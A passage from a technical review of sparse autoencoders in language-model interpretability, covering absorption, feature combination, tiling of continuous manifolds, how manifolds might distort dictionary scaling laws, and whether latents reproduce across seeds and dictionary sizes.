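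This procedure finds latents that share a category but can't tell why they share it. If n latents divide a category equally without overlap, k of them catch a fraction k/n of the cases, and the F1 score is

2k/(n + k)

With seven latents, one for each weekday, adding each one raises the score by more than 0.03, so the procedure would count a tiled weekday circle as an ordinary split. With 50 latents, it would stop counting after the eighth.

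### Absorption

In absorption, a general latent stops firing whenever a more specific latent fires, and the specific latent supplies the general feature's direction as well as its own. This can happen when the specific feature never occurs without the general one, as with the word "short", which always starts with S.

The incentive is the same triangle inequality that favours tiling. Let f₁ be the direction for "starts with S" and f₂ the direction for "short", perpendicular and of length one. Two separate latents represent f₁ + f₂ with a total activation of 2. A single latent pointing along the sum needs only √2, or about 1.41, and halves the number of active latents. The general latent must then stay silent on "short", which it can do with the encoder direction f₁ − f₂, since

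(f₁ − f₂) · (f₁ + f₂) = 0

The latent still fires normally on other words that start with S. Chanin and colleagues prove that partial versions of this solution also reconstruct perfectly and that the sparsity penalty falls steadily as absorption increases.

They also trained autoencoders on a toy dataset with four features and four latents. When the features occurred independently, each latent matched one feature. When one feature occurred only alongside another, more general feature, the autoencoder showed absorption, even though it had enough latents for every feature. Unlike tiling, absorption therefore doesn't need spare latents. If the general feature's strength varied slightly, its latent sometimes fired weakly instead of not firing at all. A BatchTopK autoencoder also showed absorption.

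The same thing happens in real dictionaries. In one for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, a latent detects tokens that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it doesn't fire on "short". A latent for variants of that word fires instead. Its direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with a probe for the letter S, about a fifth of the first latent's, but it fires about five times as strongly. Ablating it reduced the model's preference for answering S far more than ablating any other latent did. After the researchers removed the S component from its direction, ablating it had no significant effect.

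To measure how common this is, they define

absorption rate = absorbed tokens / tokens the probe classifies correctly

A token counts as absorbed if all the main latents for its first letter are inactive and one other latent, aligned with the probe, has by far the largest effect on the answer. Absorption appeared in every dictionary tested, including hundreds of public ones, and its rate is higher in larger and sparser dictionaries. The measure is conservative because it ignores cases where several latents share the absorbed direction. It would therefore miss much of any absorption on a tiled manifold, where two neighbouring latents often fire together.

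### Frequent combinations

A sparse autoencoder may still learn a joint latent for two features that can each occur alone. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Martin-Linares and Ling, 2026) gives the example of a latent for "red triangle" instead of separate ones for the colour and the shape. *Tree SAE* (2026) points out that the joint latent can reconstruct the input equally well with fewer active latents.

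An autoencoder can also combine unrelated features in one latent. *Broken Latents*, a follow-up to the absorption paper, trained an autoencoder with eight latents on four independent features, each present in 20% of samples. Two latents died, one duplicated another, and one came to represent two of the features together, although they co-occurred in only 4% of samples. When both features were present, only this joint latent fired. When the encoder and decoder were tied, so that each latent detected the same direction it wrote, the autoencoder learned the four features correctly and left the other latents unused. However, tied autoencoders trained on Gemma 2 2B still showed signs of mixed latents.

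Tiling needs neither a hierarchy nor a second feature. A single continuous variable is enough.

| Cause | Why the loss falls | What the latents look like |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refinement | each real kind gets a more accurate direction | each fires on a kind that people could name |
| Absorption | one latent replaces a general and a specific one | a general latent with gaps, and specific latents that fill them |
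| Combination | one latent replaces two that can also occur alone | a direction close to the sum of two others, which fall silent when it fires |
| Tiling | more points on the curve have a latent aimed at them | a sequence of ranges, usually with overlapping edges |

### Tests for tiling

If latents tile a variable, a researcher should be able to order them by the value at which each one peaks. They should choose the variable in advance, because almost any small set of latents can be ordered by some variable. Haiku's ten character-count latents pass this test easily, since the variable is a count and each latent is active mainly over one range of counts.

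The tuning curves should also be smooth and overlap mainly between neighbours. Subcategories can overlap too, but there is no reason for their overlaps to form a chain. The overlaps have to be examined pair by pair. Bhalla and colleagues estimate a coupling between each pair of latents, which is negative if the two tend to exclude each other. They expect strong negative couplings in shattering and a mixture of signs in dilution. But subcategories that exclude each other would also have negative couplings, as would a general latent and the specific latent that absorbs it.

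The boundaries between latents are more informative for telling tiling from other splitting. One of Haiku's character-count latents begins at character 45, though nothing about line breaking changes there. The boundary between "l" and "L", by contrast, reflects a real distinction in writing. A boundary without a natural meaning can still be stable, since dictionaries of different sizes divide Haiku's character count in much the same places.

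The most demanding test is to mix two nearby values and see whether the result is a valid value between them. On an ideal weekday circle, the average of Tuesday and Thursday points exactly at Wednesday, with 62% of the usual length. If the days had perpendicular directions, the average would be half Tuesday and half Thursday, with no Wednesday component. The mixture should also change the model's output as the in-between value would. The test can fail for values far apart on a twisting curve, because the straight line between them leaves the curve.

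Similar decoder directions are weaker evidence, because both neighbouring fragments and refined latents for related topics have them. Michaud and colleagues also warn that very high similarity can come from duplicates. A difference between a latent's encoder and decoder is ambiguous too. Chanin and colleagues suggest using this asymmetry to detect absorption, but fragments of a circle lifted away from zero can also have it. The shared direction that lifts the circle is part of every fragment's decoder, much as "starts with S" is part of the "short" latent's decoder. A tiled manifold may therefore involve absorption, with the general "weekday" direction divided among the fragments.

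Some divisions of a manifold fail these tests because they are not tiling. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) studies models that activate whole blocks of latents instead of single ones. When two blocks share a manifold, they usually represent nearly perpendicular axes of it rather than different regions. On a helix, for example, one block might represent the turning and the other the height. Both blocks respond along the whole curve, so sorting them by position would reveal nothing.

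### Mathematics and years

Chanin and colleagues illustrate feature splitting with a "math" latent that divides into "algebra" and "geometry". Most of the tests point to refinement. The subjects could be sorted by the age at which schools teach them, but there is no reason to expect latents to follow that order. The boundary has a meaning that any textbook would recognise. A text about both subjects might activate both latents, but this would indicate two topics, not a value halfway between them. (Algebraic geometry is a subject of its own, but one would hardly find it by averaging.)

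Other causes could still contribute. If the general "math" latent remains but does not activate on algebra, the cause is absorption. The one-layer model from 2023 also had latents for the word "the" in particular branches of mathematics, which combine a token and a topic. These help predict the next word, since "the" is more likely to precede "quotient" in algebra and "dataset" in machine learning.

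The evidence for tiling is mixed for years. Llama's year latents have the smooth, overlapping tuning curves that tiling predicts, but the latents for final digits cannot be sorted by year. They can be sorted by digit, with 9 next to 0, so they may tile a circle of ten positions instead of detecting digit tokens. Activity on neighbouring digits would support the circle, but a lack of it would not rule the circle out, since a latent covering a narrow part of the circle can also fire on a single digit.

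Whether the decade latents are an example of tiling depends on where their edges fall. Writers refer to "the 1980s", so a latent that is active only from 1980 to 1989 could represent a real category. A latent that covers 1983 to 1994 would be better evidence of tiling. Bhalla and colleagues describe these latents as carrying information about the decade, but either kind could do that.

Interpolation hasn't settled the matter. When Bhalla and colleagues moved Llama's activations along the year manifold, they tracked the probabilities of the tokens 17, 18, 19, 20 and 21, presumably the first two digits of a year. Those probabilities can show a change of century, but not whether the midpoint between 1987 and 1989 represents 1988. Even an experiment that distinguished individual years would test the manifold, not the latents.

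Absorption may also affect years. Martin-Linares and Ling describe how a latent for numerical quantities can stop firing on dates once dates have their own latents. Comparing the latent's activations on "1987" as a year and "1987" as a number of objects would show whether this happens.

### Three latents for the same characters

A family of latents can also split for more than one reason. Gurnee and colleagues show three latents from Haiku that all fire between about 20 and 45 characters into a line. One fires regardless of line width, another fires more on long lines, and the third fires more near the width limit. Because all three cover the same range of character counts, finer tiling of the count doesn't explain why there are three.

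Absorption isn't a good explanation either. If absorption were the cause, the general latent would not fire where a more specific one does, but the first latent fires at all widths. It might still fire more weakly at some widths, as in partial absorption.

The other two latents look more like combinations of a range of counts with a condition on the line. Both conditions may depend on the number of characters remaining, since at 20 to 45 characters a long line has many left and a line close to its limit has few. The second and third latents could therefore be fragments from opposite ends of the range of characters remaining, each combined with the same range of counts.

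This would make them both combination latents and tiles. Two continuous variables define a surface, and a latent for one range of each covers a patch of it. Plotting the three latents against both variables would show whether their ranges are patches with smooth edges, and whether other latents cover the rest of the surface. Gurnee and colleagues treat the three latents as evidence of some feature splitting.

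### Undecided cases

The tests work poorly for variables with few values, such as weekdays. Interpolation helps show that the network uses a circle, but it doesn't show whether the latents are fragments of that circle or detectors for single days. Shattering causes a similar problem even when a variable has many values, because latents that hardly overlap have few smooth transitions to examine.

Other continuous variables have named regions. Temperature is continuous, but "freezing" and "warm" are categories, and a network may represent both the number and the category. A latent whose active range ends near the freezing point could be a tile that happens to end there, or it could represent a real category. Changing the unit from Fahrenheit to Celsius would show whether the edge of that range follows the physical temperature or the written number, but a latent whose edge follows the physical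 temperature could still be either a tile or a category latent.

Failing to find an order among latents is also weak evidence against tiling, because the researcher may have tried the wrong variable. For example, the eleven San Francisco latents look like refinement, with each representing a more specific concept. But places also have coordinates, so some of the latents could cover overlapping areas of a map. Testing this would require plotting their activations against the locations of the places mentioned and checking whether the edges of each latent's area follow neighbourhoods or cut across them.

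## Do manifolds distort scaling laws?

A dictionary can't use the same latent both to divide one feature more finely and to represent another. If tiling a common manifold lowers the loss more than representing a rare feature does, a larger dictionary may put most of its extra latents into tiling. Its loss would still fall smoothly, so the scaling curve would not reveal the problem. Michaud and colleagues worked out when this would happen, but did not settle whether it happens in real dictionaries.

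### The measured law

Gao and colleagues fitted a scaling law to TopK autoencoders trained on one layer of GPT-4, about five sixths of the way through the model. Their formula gives the reconstruction error for any number of latents n and any number of active latents k, as long as k is small. For k = 50 it works out to

error ≈ 1.68 n^(−0.181) + 0.19

where 1 is the error from always predicting the average activation. The first term is a power law, and ten times as many latents reduce it by about a third. The second term is a floor that no number of latents can remove. With 16 million latents the first term is down to 0.08, so the floor makes up about 70% of the error.

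Gao and colleagues were not sure at first that the error should have a floor. They suggest that activations may contain other kinds of structure, or noise that no dictionary can learn efficiently. They also warn against comparing dictionaries of different sizes by their error, because having more latents to choose from makes a low error easier to reach. Researchers want the latents from an autoencoder, and the scaling law doesn't show what the extra ones represent.

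### A budget of latents

Michaud and colleagues adapted their model from a theory of how neural networks themselves scale. In *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, Brill (2024) assumed that data fall into separate clusters of very unequal size and that a network divides a fixed capacity among them. Michaud and colleagues replace the clusters with features and the capacity with latents.

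They assume that each latent fires for only one feature, that its decoder direction lies in that feature's subspace, and that the subspaces of different features are perpendicular. Squared errors in perpendicular subspaces add up, and so do L1 and L0 penalties on separate latents. The average loss is therefore

p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + p₃L₃(n₃) + …

where pᵢ is the fraction of activations that contain feature i, nᵢ is the number of latents spent on it, and Lᵢ is its per-feature loss curve. The nᵢ must add up to N, the size of the dictionary. Training then amounts to choosing how many latents each feature gets.

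Real dictionaries break all three assumptions to some degree. Absorption and combination latents represent more than one feature, and features in superposition can't all be perpendicular. The model also doesn't strictly cover TopK autoencoders, including the ones used for the GPT-4 law, because features that occur together have to split the k active latents between them.

The simplest case has only discrete features, each either absent or present at strength 1. A feature without a latent then costs 1, and a feature with one latent costs only the sparsity penalty λ. Further latents bring nothing, so the best dictionary gives one latent to each of the N most common features. Suppose that frequency falls with rank as

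pᵢ ∝ i^(−(1+α))

The features beyond rank N then contribute a loss proportional to N^(−α), which gives a power law like the one in real dictionaries. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) uses the same reasoning to explain how neural networks scale, with discrete skills that the networks learn in order of usefulness. The reasoning also fits a finding by Anthropic's researchers that the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet acquired latents for concepts roughly in order of the concepts' frequency.

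### Two regimes

Now suppose that every feature is a manifold whose loss falls gradually, as L(n) = n^(−β). One more latent for feature i reduces the total loss by about

β pᵢ nᵢ^(−(1+β))

In the best allocation this gain is the same for every feature, since otherwise moving a latent from one feature to another would lower the loss. Solving for nᵢ gives

nᵢ ∝ pᵢ^(1/(1+β)) ∝ i^(−g), with g = (1+α)/(1+β)

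Let F be the number of features that get any latents. The rarest of them has about one, so nᵢ = (F/i)^g, and the total is

N = F^g (1 + 2^(−g) + 3^(−g) + … + F^(−g))

If α is below β, then g is below 1 and the sum in brackets keeps growing with F. N is then about F/(1 − g), so the number of features found is a fixed fraction of the number of latents. If β is below α, the sum approaches a constant, and F grows only as N^(1/g).

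| | α < β | β < α |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Features found | ∝ N | ∝ N^((1+β)/(1+α)) |
| Loss | ∝ N^(−α) | ∝ N^(−β) |
| Latents on the most common feature | a shrinking share | a fixed share |

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, F grows as N^0.7, so each tenfold increase in latents yields five times as many features and halves the number found per latent. The loss falls by 11% each time.

Even in the harmless regime, an SAE can waste most of its latents. When α = 0.5 and β = 1, a quarter of the latents capture new features, but when β = 0.6, only about 6% do. In this regime, the fraction doesn't fall as the dictionary grows.

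Brill tested the allocation rule on simulated data with α = 1 and β = 0.5, values that fall in the second regime. Of 2,000 random ways to divide 500 units of capacity, the best were close to the predicted one. This supports the rule as a description of the optimum, but it doesn't show that gradient descent would find that optimum, because Brill set the divisions directly.

A pure power law also undervalues new features, because it assigns a feature a loss of 1 whether it has one latent or none. On a real manifold, the first few latents remove most of the loss (97% of it for the circle in the earlier calculation). Correcting this would raise the number of features found by a constant factor but leave the exponent unchanged.

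### One manifold and 100 million latents

A single manifold can cause the problem. Michaud and colleagues set α to 0.5 and simulated a case in which the most common feature has the loss curve n^(−β) and all the others are discrete. When β was far below α, a simulated dictionary with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

Equating marginal gains shows where this number comes from. Measure frequencies relative to the most common feature, so that the feature at rank F has frequency F^(−1.5). Giving that feature its first latent saves F^(−1.5), and giving the manifold one more saves βn^(−(1+β)). The dictionary stops adding features where the two are equal:

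F^(−1.5) = β n^(−(1+β))

With β = 0.05 and n close to 100 million, F is 2.9 million. This agrees with the simulation but doesn't determine β, because any value from about 0.025 to 0.1 gives a result that rounds to 3 million. β = 0.05 is also nearly the worst case. If β is much larger, the manifold's loss soon becomes so low that little is left to gain, and if β is much smaller, the curve is so flat that extra latents hardly help.

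The same equation gives the result for smaller dictionaries when β = 0.05:

| Latents | Features found | Features per 100 latents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 3,500 | 35 |
| 100,000 | 20,000 | 20 |
| 1 million | 108,000 | 11 |
| 10 million | 560,000 | 5.6 |
| 100 million | 2.9 million | 2.9 |

The allocation minimises the loss, although it looks absurd. Increasing the manifold's share from 3 million latents to 97 million lowers the loss by 0.076. Using those extra latents for the next 94 million features instead would lower it by only 0.001, because those features are so rare.

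Whether manifolds distort scaling laws depends heavily on the shape of their loss curves. With β = 0.05, the manifold still has 40% of its original loss after 97 million latents, so adding more keeps reducing the loss. A circle's ideal L1 penalty, by contrast, approaches its minimum as 1/n². Even if a circle were the most common feature, equating gains with λ = 0.1 would give it only about 9,000 of the 100 million latents.

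### How fast do feature frequencies fall?

Whether real dictionaries are in the harmful regime depends on α and β, and nobody has measured either directly. To estimate α, Michaud and colleagues used Gemma Scope, a public collection of JumpReLU autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models. They ranked the latents by how often they fire and measured the slope of frequency against rank on a log-log plot, between ranks 100 and 10,000. The slope was −0.74 for a dictionary with 16,000 latents and −0.57 for one with 32,000. If each latent matched one feature, they write, α would be about 0.5 to 0.7.

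The range of 0.5 to 0.7 for α seems to be a mistake. It treats the slope as −α, but the paper defines the slope as −(1+α), so the two measurements give α = −0.26 and α = −0.43.

A negative α is below any possible β, so it would put these dictionaries in the harmless regime. But α can't be negative across all features. The frequencies add up to the average number of features present in an activation, and with a negative α that sum would grow without limit as rarer features were included. The true curve must therefore become steeper somewhere beyond the measured ranks, and large dictionaries use their extra latents for those rarer features.

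Latent frequencies are also a poor guide to feature frequencies if there is tiling, since a common manifold with many latents appears in the ranking as many rare latents. If the same number of latents fires at every point of every manifold, each latent's frequency is proportional to pᵢ/nᵢ, and the allocation rule makes this

pᵢ^(β/(1+β))

With β = 0.05 the exponent is only 0.048, so latents would fire almost equally often. In a dictionary of 16,000 latents with α = 0.5, the most common latent would fire only about 1.5 times as often as the rarest. The measured slope of −0.74 means a thirtyfold difference in firing frequency between ranks 100 and 10,000 alone. That is fairly good evidence against the version of the model where every feature is a slowly improving manifold. A single dominant manifold among discrete features would instead produce a long flat stretch in the ranking, which Michaud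 and colleagues don't report.

They also suggest, more speculatively, that if features are the units that explain how language models scale, α might equal the models' own scaling exponents, which other researchers have estimated at 0.07 and 0.34.

| Source of the estimate | α | Features found with ten times the latents, if β = 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Latent frequencies, as the paper reads them | 0.5 to 0.7 | 5.0 to 4.1 times |
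| Latent frequencies, by the paper's definition | −0.43 to −0.26 | 10 times |
| Scaling of language models | 0.07 to 0.34 | 9.6 to 6.1 times |

The loss curve can't show whether a dictionary is in the harmless regime, because in this model its exponent is the smaller of α and β. If the 0.181 measured on GPT-4 is α, the dictionary is in that regime. If it is β and α is 0.5, increasing the number of latents tenfold increases the number of features found about sixfold.

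### Which manifolds could take over?

The value β = 0.05 comes from the toy experiments on hollow spheres of dimension 6 to 8. It is the exponent for the total loss, but allocation depends only on the part of the loss that adding latents can remove. For that part, the −2/D rule (where D is the intrinsic dimension) gives an exponent of about 0.3. With α = 0.5, an SAE with ten times as many latents would then learn about seven times as many features, instead of five times as many.

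Combining the −2/D rule with the threshold β < α gives a condition on the manifold itself. It can take a lasting share of the dictionary only if

2/D < α, or D > 2/α

At α = 0.5, only manifolds with more than four intrinsic dimensions qualify. The limit is about three at α = 0.7 and about six at α = 0.34. Manifolds below the limit still gain latents as the dictionary grows, but their share of it shrinks. These limits are calculated for ideal codes, and no one has tested them on a trained dictionary.

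Brill's theory has a similar term, n^(−c/D), where c is at least 2 for piecewise-constant models and at least 4 for piecewise-linear ones. A dictionary with one active latent per point is close to the constant case. If a TopK dictionary had enough active latents to interpolate between neighbouring directions, its squared error would fall at least as fast as n^(−4/D), and the limit at α = 0.5 would rise to eight dimensions.

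The best-documented manifolds in language models are well below these limits. A character count, a year and a weekday each have one coordinate, and a place on a map has two. A manifold with many more coordinates would be harder to recognise, though, because a researcher would have to know which variables to plot.

Trained autoencoders may also tile manifolds differently from ideal codes. In the allocation model, the early plateau on toy features of varying strength acts like an infinite β, and each manifold uses a fixed number of latents. Michaud and colleagues call this probably the strongest argument against harmful scaling, though it is weaker for manifolds lifted away from zero. Another encouraging sign is that the number of character-count latents in Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to stay at about ten in dictionaries of different sizes.

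### Neighbouring decoder directions

A dictionary that uses thousands of latents to cover a low-dimensional manifold should contain many nearly parallel decoder directions. Michaud and colleagues looked for them in Gemma Scope dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B by finding each latent's most similar neighbour. The similarities were well above those between random directions, but few were extremely high.

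Some of the dictionaries had between 10 and 100 latents whose nearest neighbour had a cosine similarity above 0.97. Michaud and colleagues looked more closely at one dictionary of about 262,000 latents and found that these neighbours were all dead, meaning they never fired in over 250 million tokens. The pairs therefore weren't dividing a manifold between them. Many of the live latents in these pairs fire on single digits or single letters, and the researchers wonder whether the autoencoder began to tile some manifold during training before the sparsity penalty killed one latent of each pair.

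They also trained a ReLU autoencoder with 7,680 latents on Inception-v1, an image classifier. A meaningful fraction of the autoencoder's latents had very close neighbours. But these may be duplicates, which an L1 penalty does little to discourage, because two identical latents that share an activation are penalised no more than one. The tuning of each close pair would show whether the two latents cover neighbouring ranges or the same one.

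The Gemma result does not rule out heavy tiling of high-dimensional manifolds. The test would detect heavy tiling of a circle, because neighbours on a flat circle reach a similarity of 0.97 once there are 26 latents. In higher dimensions, latents have much more room to spread out. If they pointed in random directions on a six-dimensional sphere, it would take about 30,000 of them before a typical one had a neighbour that close, and far more if they were evenly spaced. By the −2/D rule, high-dimensional manifolds are the most able to take over a dictionary, and they are also the ones this test is least likely to reveal.

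### Counting the features found

Comparing dictionaries of different sizes is more direct. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* examines GPT-2 autoencoders with between 768 and nearly 100,000 latents and reports that the larger ones learn both latents similar to those in smaller dictionaries and entirely new ones. Both regimes predict this, but they differ in how quickly new features appear as dictionaries grow.

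One could measure the rate by taking a long list of concepts with known frequencies and finding the rarest that still have a latent. In the harmless regime, the frequency below which concepts have no latent falls as N^(−(1+α)), and in the harmful regime as N^(−(1+β)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, ten times the latents would reach concepts about 32 times rarer in the first case and 11 times rarer in the second. The concepts would have to be discrete, because several latents tiling one concept would distort the count.

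Dead latents would also have to be excluded. Gao and colleagues note that only 12 million of the 34 million latents in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary were alive. Dead latents also reduce the number of features found, but they result from a failure of training, whereas in the harmful regime every latent is active and lowers the loss.

### Differences between layers

The GPT-4 law covers a single layer. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) used 844 Gemma Scope autoencoders to measure how error falls with dictionary size at all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. With 50 active latents, the exponent starts high near the input, drops in the middle layers, and then peaks about five sixths of the way through the model. The exponent there is within about 0.03 of the GPT-4 value.

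Extra latents help less at layers where the activations form a more curved or higher-dimensional cloud. In the 9B model, curvature alone accounts for 93% of the variation in the exponent between layers, and intrinsic dimension alone for 81%. The two overlap too much to separate their effects using these figures. But together they predicted the exponent in held-out blocks of layers better than any curve based on depth alone.

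Most layers have dictionaries of only two sizes, which is too few to estimate a floor, and ignoring a floor makes the exponent look smaller. At the two sizes available for the 9B model, 16K and 128K latents, ignoring the floor in the GPT-4 formula would make the exponent appear to be 0.10 instead of 0.18. A low exponent in a middle layer could therefore mean slow improvement or a high floor. The larger dictionaries also had different training budgets, which could affect the measured exponent.

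To separate the effects of intrinsic dimension and curvature, Zaher and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders on 150 synthetic manifolds, one at a time, with 256 to 4,096 latents. Among manifolds of at least seven dimensions, intrinsic dimension explained 82% of the variation in how fast reconstruction error fell as latents were added, and curvature explained only 9%. Curvature mattered more for the error that remained at 4,096 latents, where it explained 51% of the variation and intrinsic dimension explained 23%. The autoencoders reconstructed flat manifolds almost perfectly.

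This supports the idea that β depends mainly on intrinsic dimension. But it doesn't give a β for any feature in Gemma, because the dimension measured there describes whole activations, which combine all the features present. A layer could have a high intrinsic dimension because it contains a few complicated manifolds or because many simple ones occur together. Only the complicated ones would risk taking up most of a dictionary's latents.

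### Dark matter

Researchers call the part of the activations that a dictionary doesn't explain its "dark matter". Harmful scaling would add to it, since rare features would stay undiscovered even in dictionaries with more than enough latents to represent them. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) splits the error into a part that a linear map can predict from the original activation and a nonlinear remainder. The linear part made up 15% to 72% of the error's variance, depending on the dictionary.

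The split helps here because missed features and coarse tiling leave different kinds of error. If a dictionary misses a feature that has its own direction, the error contains that direction whenever the feature is present, and a linear map can predict much of it. Coarse tiling leaves an error that changes direction many times along the manifold. For a circle with eight evenly spaced latents, one active at each point, a linear map can predict only 5% of the error's variance, so almost all of the tiling error would count as nonlinear.

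In the middle layers of the Gemma models, the nonlinear part of the autoencoders' error stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew at a fixed sparsity, while the linear part shrank. Engels, Smith and Tegmark suggest that the features still to be learned are mostly in the linear part. Autoencoders they trained on the nonlinear part reconstructed it worse, and had less interpretable latents, than those trained on the linear part. Optimizing the activations for each input, instead of computing them in one pass of the encoder, reduced the nonlinear error only slightly, so the encoder is probably not the main cause.

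A constant nonlinear error is hard to reconcile with steady tiling of simple curves. If the error came from curves that gained latents in proportion to the dictionary's size, with one latent firing at each point, ten times the latents would reduce it a hundredfold. High-dimensional manifolds could still explain the result, because their error could fall as slowly as n^(−0.05), which is only 11% for every tenfold increase in latents and easy to mistake for a constant. Noise, or curvature that the active latents can't fit, would also produce a nearly constant error.

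The linear part might be more informative, because it should contain the missed features. With α = 0.5, each tenfold increase in latents reduces the loss from undiscovered features to 32% of its previous value in the harmless regime, and to 45% in the harmful regime with β = 0.05. But the harmless regime with α = 0.35 would also give 45%, so even this comparison requires an independent estimate of how fast feature frequencies fall.

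## Do the same fragments appear in every dictionary?

To count the features that different dictionaries find, researchers must be able to recognise the same latent in two of them. This is harder when the latents are fragments of a manifold. An autoencoder that tiles a curve may be able to divide it between latents in many equally good ways, so a second training run could put the boundaries somewhere else.

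### Circles and intervals

If every angle on a circle is equally common and n evenly spaced latents cover it, rotating all the latents together doesn't change the average reconstruction error or the average sparsity penalty. Rotating by the full spacing, 360°/n, gives the same set of latents, but any smaller rotation gives a different dictionary with the same loss. Which of these dictionaries training finds depends on the random starting weights. Similarly, in a compact code, four latents along u, −u, v and −v work equally well at any rotation. Bhalla and colleagues suggest more generally that dictionaries differ between runs partly because several equivalent bases or tilings can represent one manifold.

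The ends of an interval remove this freedom. Suppose n points represent a variable spread evenly over a straight interval, with each value assigned to its nearest point. The squared error is lowest only when the points sit in the middle of n equal pieces. Shifting all the points by half a spacing makes one end piece 50% longer and raises the total error by a fraction 3/n. That is 30% for ten points but only 0.3% for 1,000, so the ends constrain the position of a coarse tiling much more than that of a fine one.

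Uneven data can also fix where latents fall on a circle. For example, most weekday activations lie in seven clusters, so latents for single days should end up in the same places in every dictionary.

### Character counts at different dictionary sizes

The character count runs along an interval, and dictionaries of different sizes divide it in much the same places. Gurnee and colleagues also found that the ranges widen along the line in the same way and that the decoder directions have a fairly consistent geometry. They call this tiling canonical "in some sense" and hypothesize that the start of the line anchors it.

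An anchor can't fully explain why dictionaries of different sizes agree. If the ends alone set the positions, a dictionary with twelve latents for the count would place nearly all its boundaries differently from a dictionary with ten. The number of latents must also stay about the same across sizes, and the start of the line doesn't fix that number. It might stay stable because finer tiling brings only small gains.

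Other points along the line may also anchor the latents, not just its start. Several attention heads each contribute part of the curve's bending, and sharper bends at particular counts could attract latents. If the start matters most, the boundaries should agree best across dictionaries at low counts and less well further along the line. Gurnee and colleagues compare the tuning curves by eye and don't report how much dictionaries of one size vary between seeds, which would test more directly whether the boundaries are arbitrary.

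### Different architectures on one manifold

Bhalla and colleagues compared their Llama autoencoders using optimal transport, which here matches the latents of two dictionaries so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. The latents' decoder directions agreed weakly. Their activations on random inputs were slightly more consistent but showed no clear alignment, while their activations on points from a single manifold agreed strongly. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that the dictionaries share the geometry that their latents jointly represent, but not the individual latents.

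Some of this agreement is unavoidable. As they say elsewhere in the paper, an autoencoder that reconstructs activations well must preserve their geometry. If the prompts differ mainly in the year, most of the variation in any good dictionary's activations will come from the year too. They give no numbers for the comparison, so it is unclear whether the individual tuning curves match or only the overall coordinate does. None of the autoencoders they list differ only in their seed, so the comparison mixes the effect of random starting weights with the effects of architecture, size and sparsity.

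Their weekday plots show wedge-shaped regions for TopK and straight-edged ones for L1, which suggests how dictionaries can match on a manifold but differ around it. If an activation for Tuesday shrinks towards the centre without changing direction, it should stay in the same TopK wedge, but in an L1 autoencoder it could cross into another latent's region. Ordinary weekday prompts wouldn't reveal this difference because their activations lie near the circle. An experiment that weakens an activation or pushes it off the circle might give different results with the two dictionaries.

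### Different seeds

Dictionaries also differ in features unrelated to manifolds. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained TopK autoencoders on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order and changing only the seed. They paired latents one to one between autoencoders to maximize average cosine similarity, once for the encoder directions and once for the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same counterpart, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

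Paulo and Belrose found that dictionaries trained with different seeds shared only 42% of their latents. The figure was 30% for dictionaries four times as large, trained on Llama 3 8B. When they used nine seeds for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. That share fell slowly as they added seeds, and the best-fitting curve levels off above zero. Overlap rose with longer training but fell with more latents or more active latents.

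Other studies find much more agreement. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2 and checked how often each latent reappeared in the others. The threshold was again 0.7, but they compared only the decoder directions. About 52% of the latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other autoencoders, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%.

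*Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) reports a consistency of about 0.80 for TopK autoencoders on language-model activations. This is the average similarity of matched pairs, not the share of latents that match, so many pairs could still be poor matches. For example, the average would be 0.80 if 70% of the pairs had a similarity of 0.97 and the rest only 0.4.

Song and colleagues also explain when a dictionary should be unique, apart from the order and scale of its latents. Each activation must be an exact sum of at most k latents, the data must be varied enough, and no two different codes with at most k active latents may produce the same vector. A tiled circle breaks the last condition when k is 2 or more. A latent that lies between two others points along a mixture of them, so the dictionary can produce the same vector with that latent alone or with its two neighbours. The guarantee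 therefore doesn't cover tiled manifolds, although training could still give the same results each time.

### Different sizes

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared GPT-2 autoencoders of different sizes by moving latents between them, which they call stitching. They treat a latent in the larger autoencoder as novel if its similarity to every latent in the smaller one is below 0.7. Adding a novel latent to the smaller autoencoder usually lowers the reconstruction error. Adding one with a close match usually raises the error, because the autoencoder then represents the same information twice. They therefore use such latents to replace their counterparts in the smaller autoencoder.

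Of the 1,536 latents in one dictionary, 657 had no close match in a dictionary half the size. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure", and the closest latents in the smaller dictionary have a similarity to it of only about 0.3. Adding all 657 to the smaller dictionary cut its error by almost 10%. Dictionaries of equal size matched each other much better.

| Comparison | Dictionaries | Latents with a match |
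| --- | --- | --- |
| Paulo and Belrose, two seeds | Llama 3 8B, 131K latents | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose, two seeds | Pythia-160M, 33K latents | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues, average over 96 seeds | GPT-2, 16K latents | 75% |
| Leask and colleagues, equal sizes | GPT-2, L1 penalty | 94% |
| Leask and colleagues, larger against smaller | GPT-2, 1,536 and 768 latents | 57% |

The rows differ in model, layer, architecture and matching rule, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of size. The L1 penalty and the smaller dictionaries probably account for much of the 94%. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap with L1 than with TopK.

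Some latents in the larger dictionaries resemble several latents in a smaller one. Leask and colleagues describe these as interpolations or compositions, and focus mostly on composition. To test that idea, they trained a meta-SAE, a second autoencoder that takes the first one's decoder directions as inputs. It breaks a latent for Einstein into parts related to science, Germany and fame, among others. Across the whole dictionary, it explains about 55% of the variance of the decoder directions.

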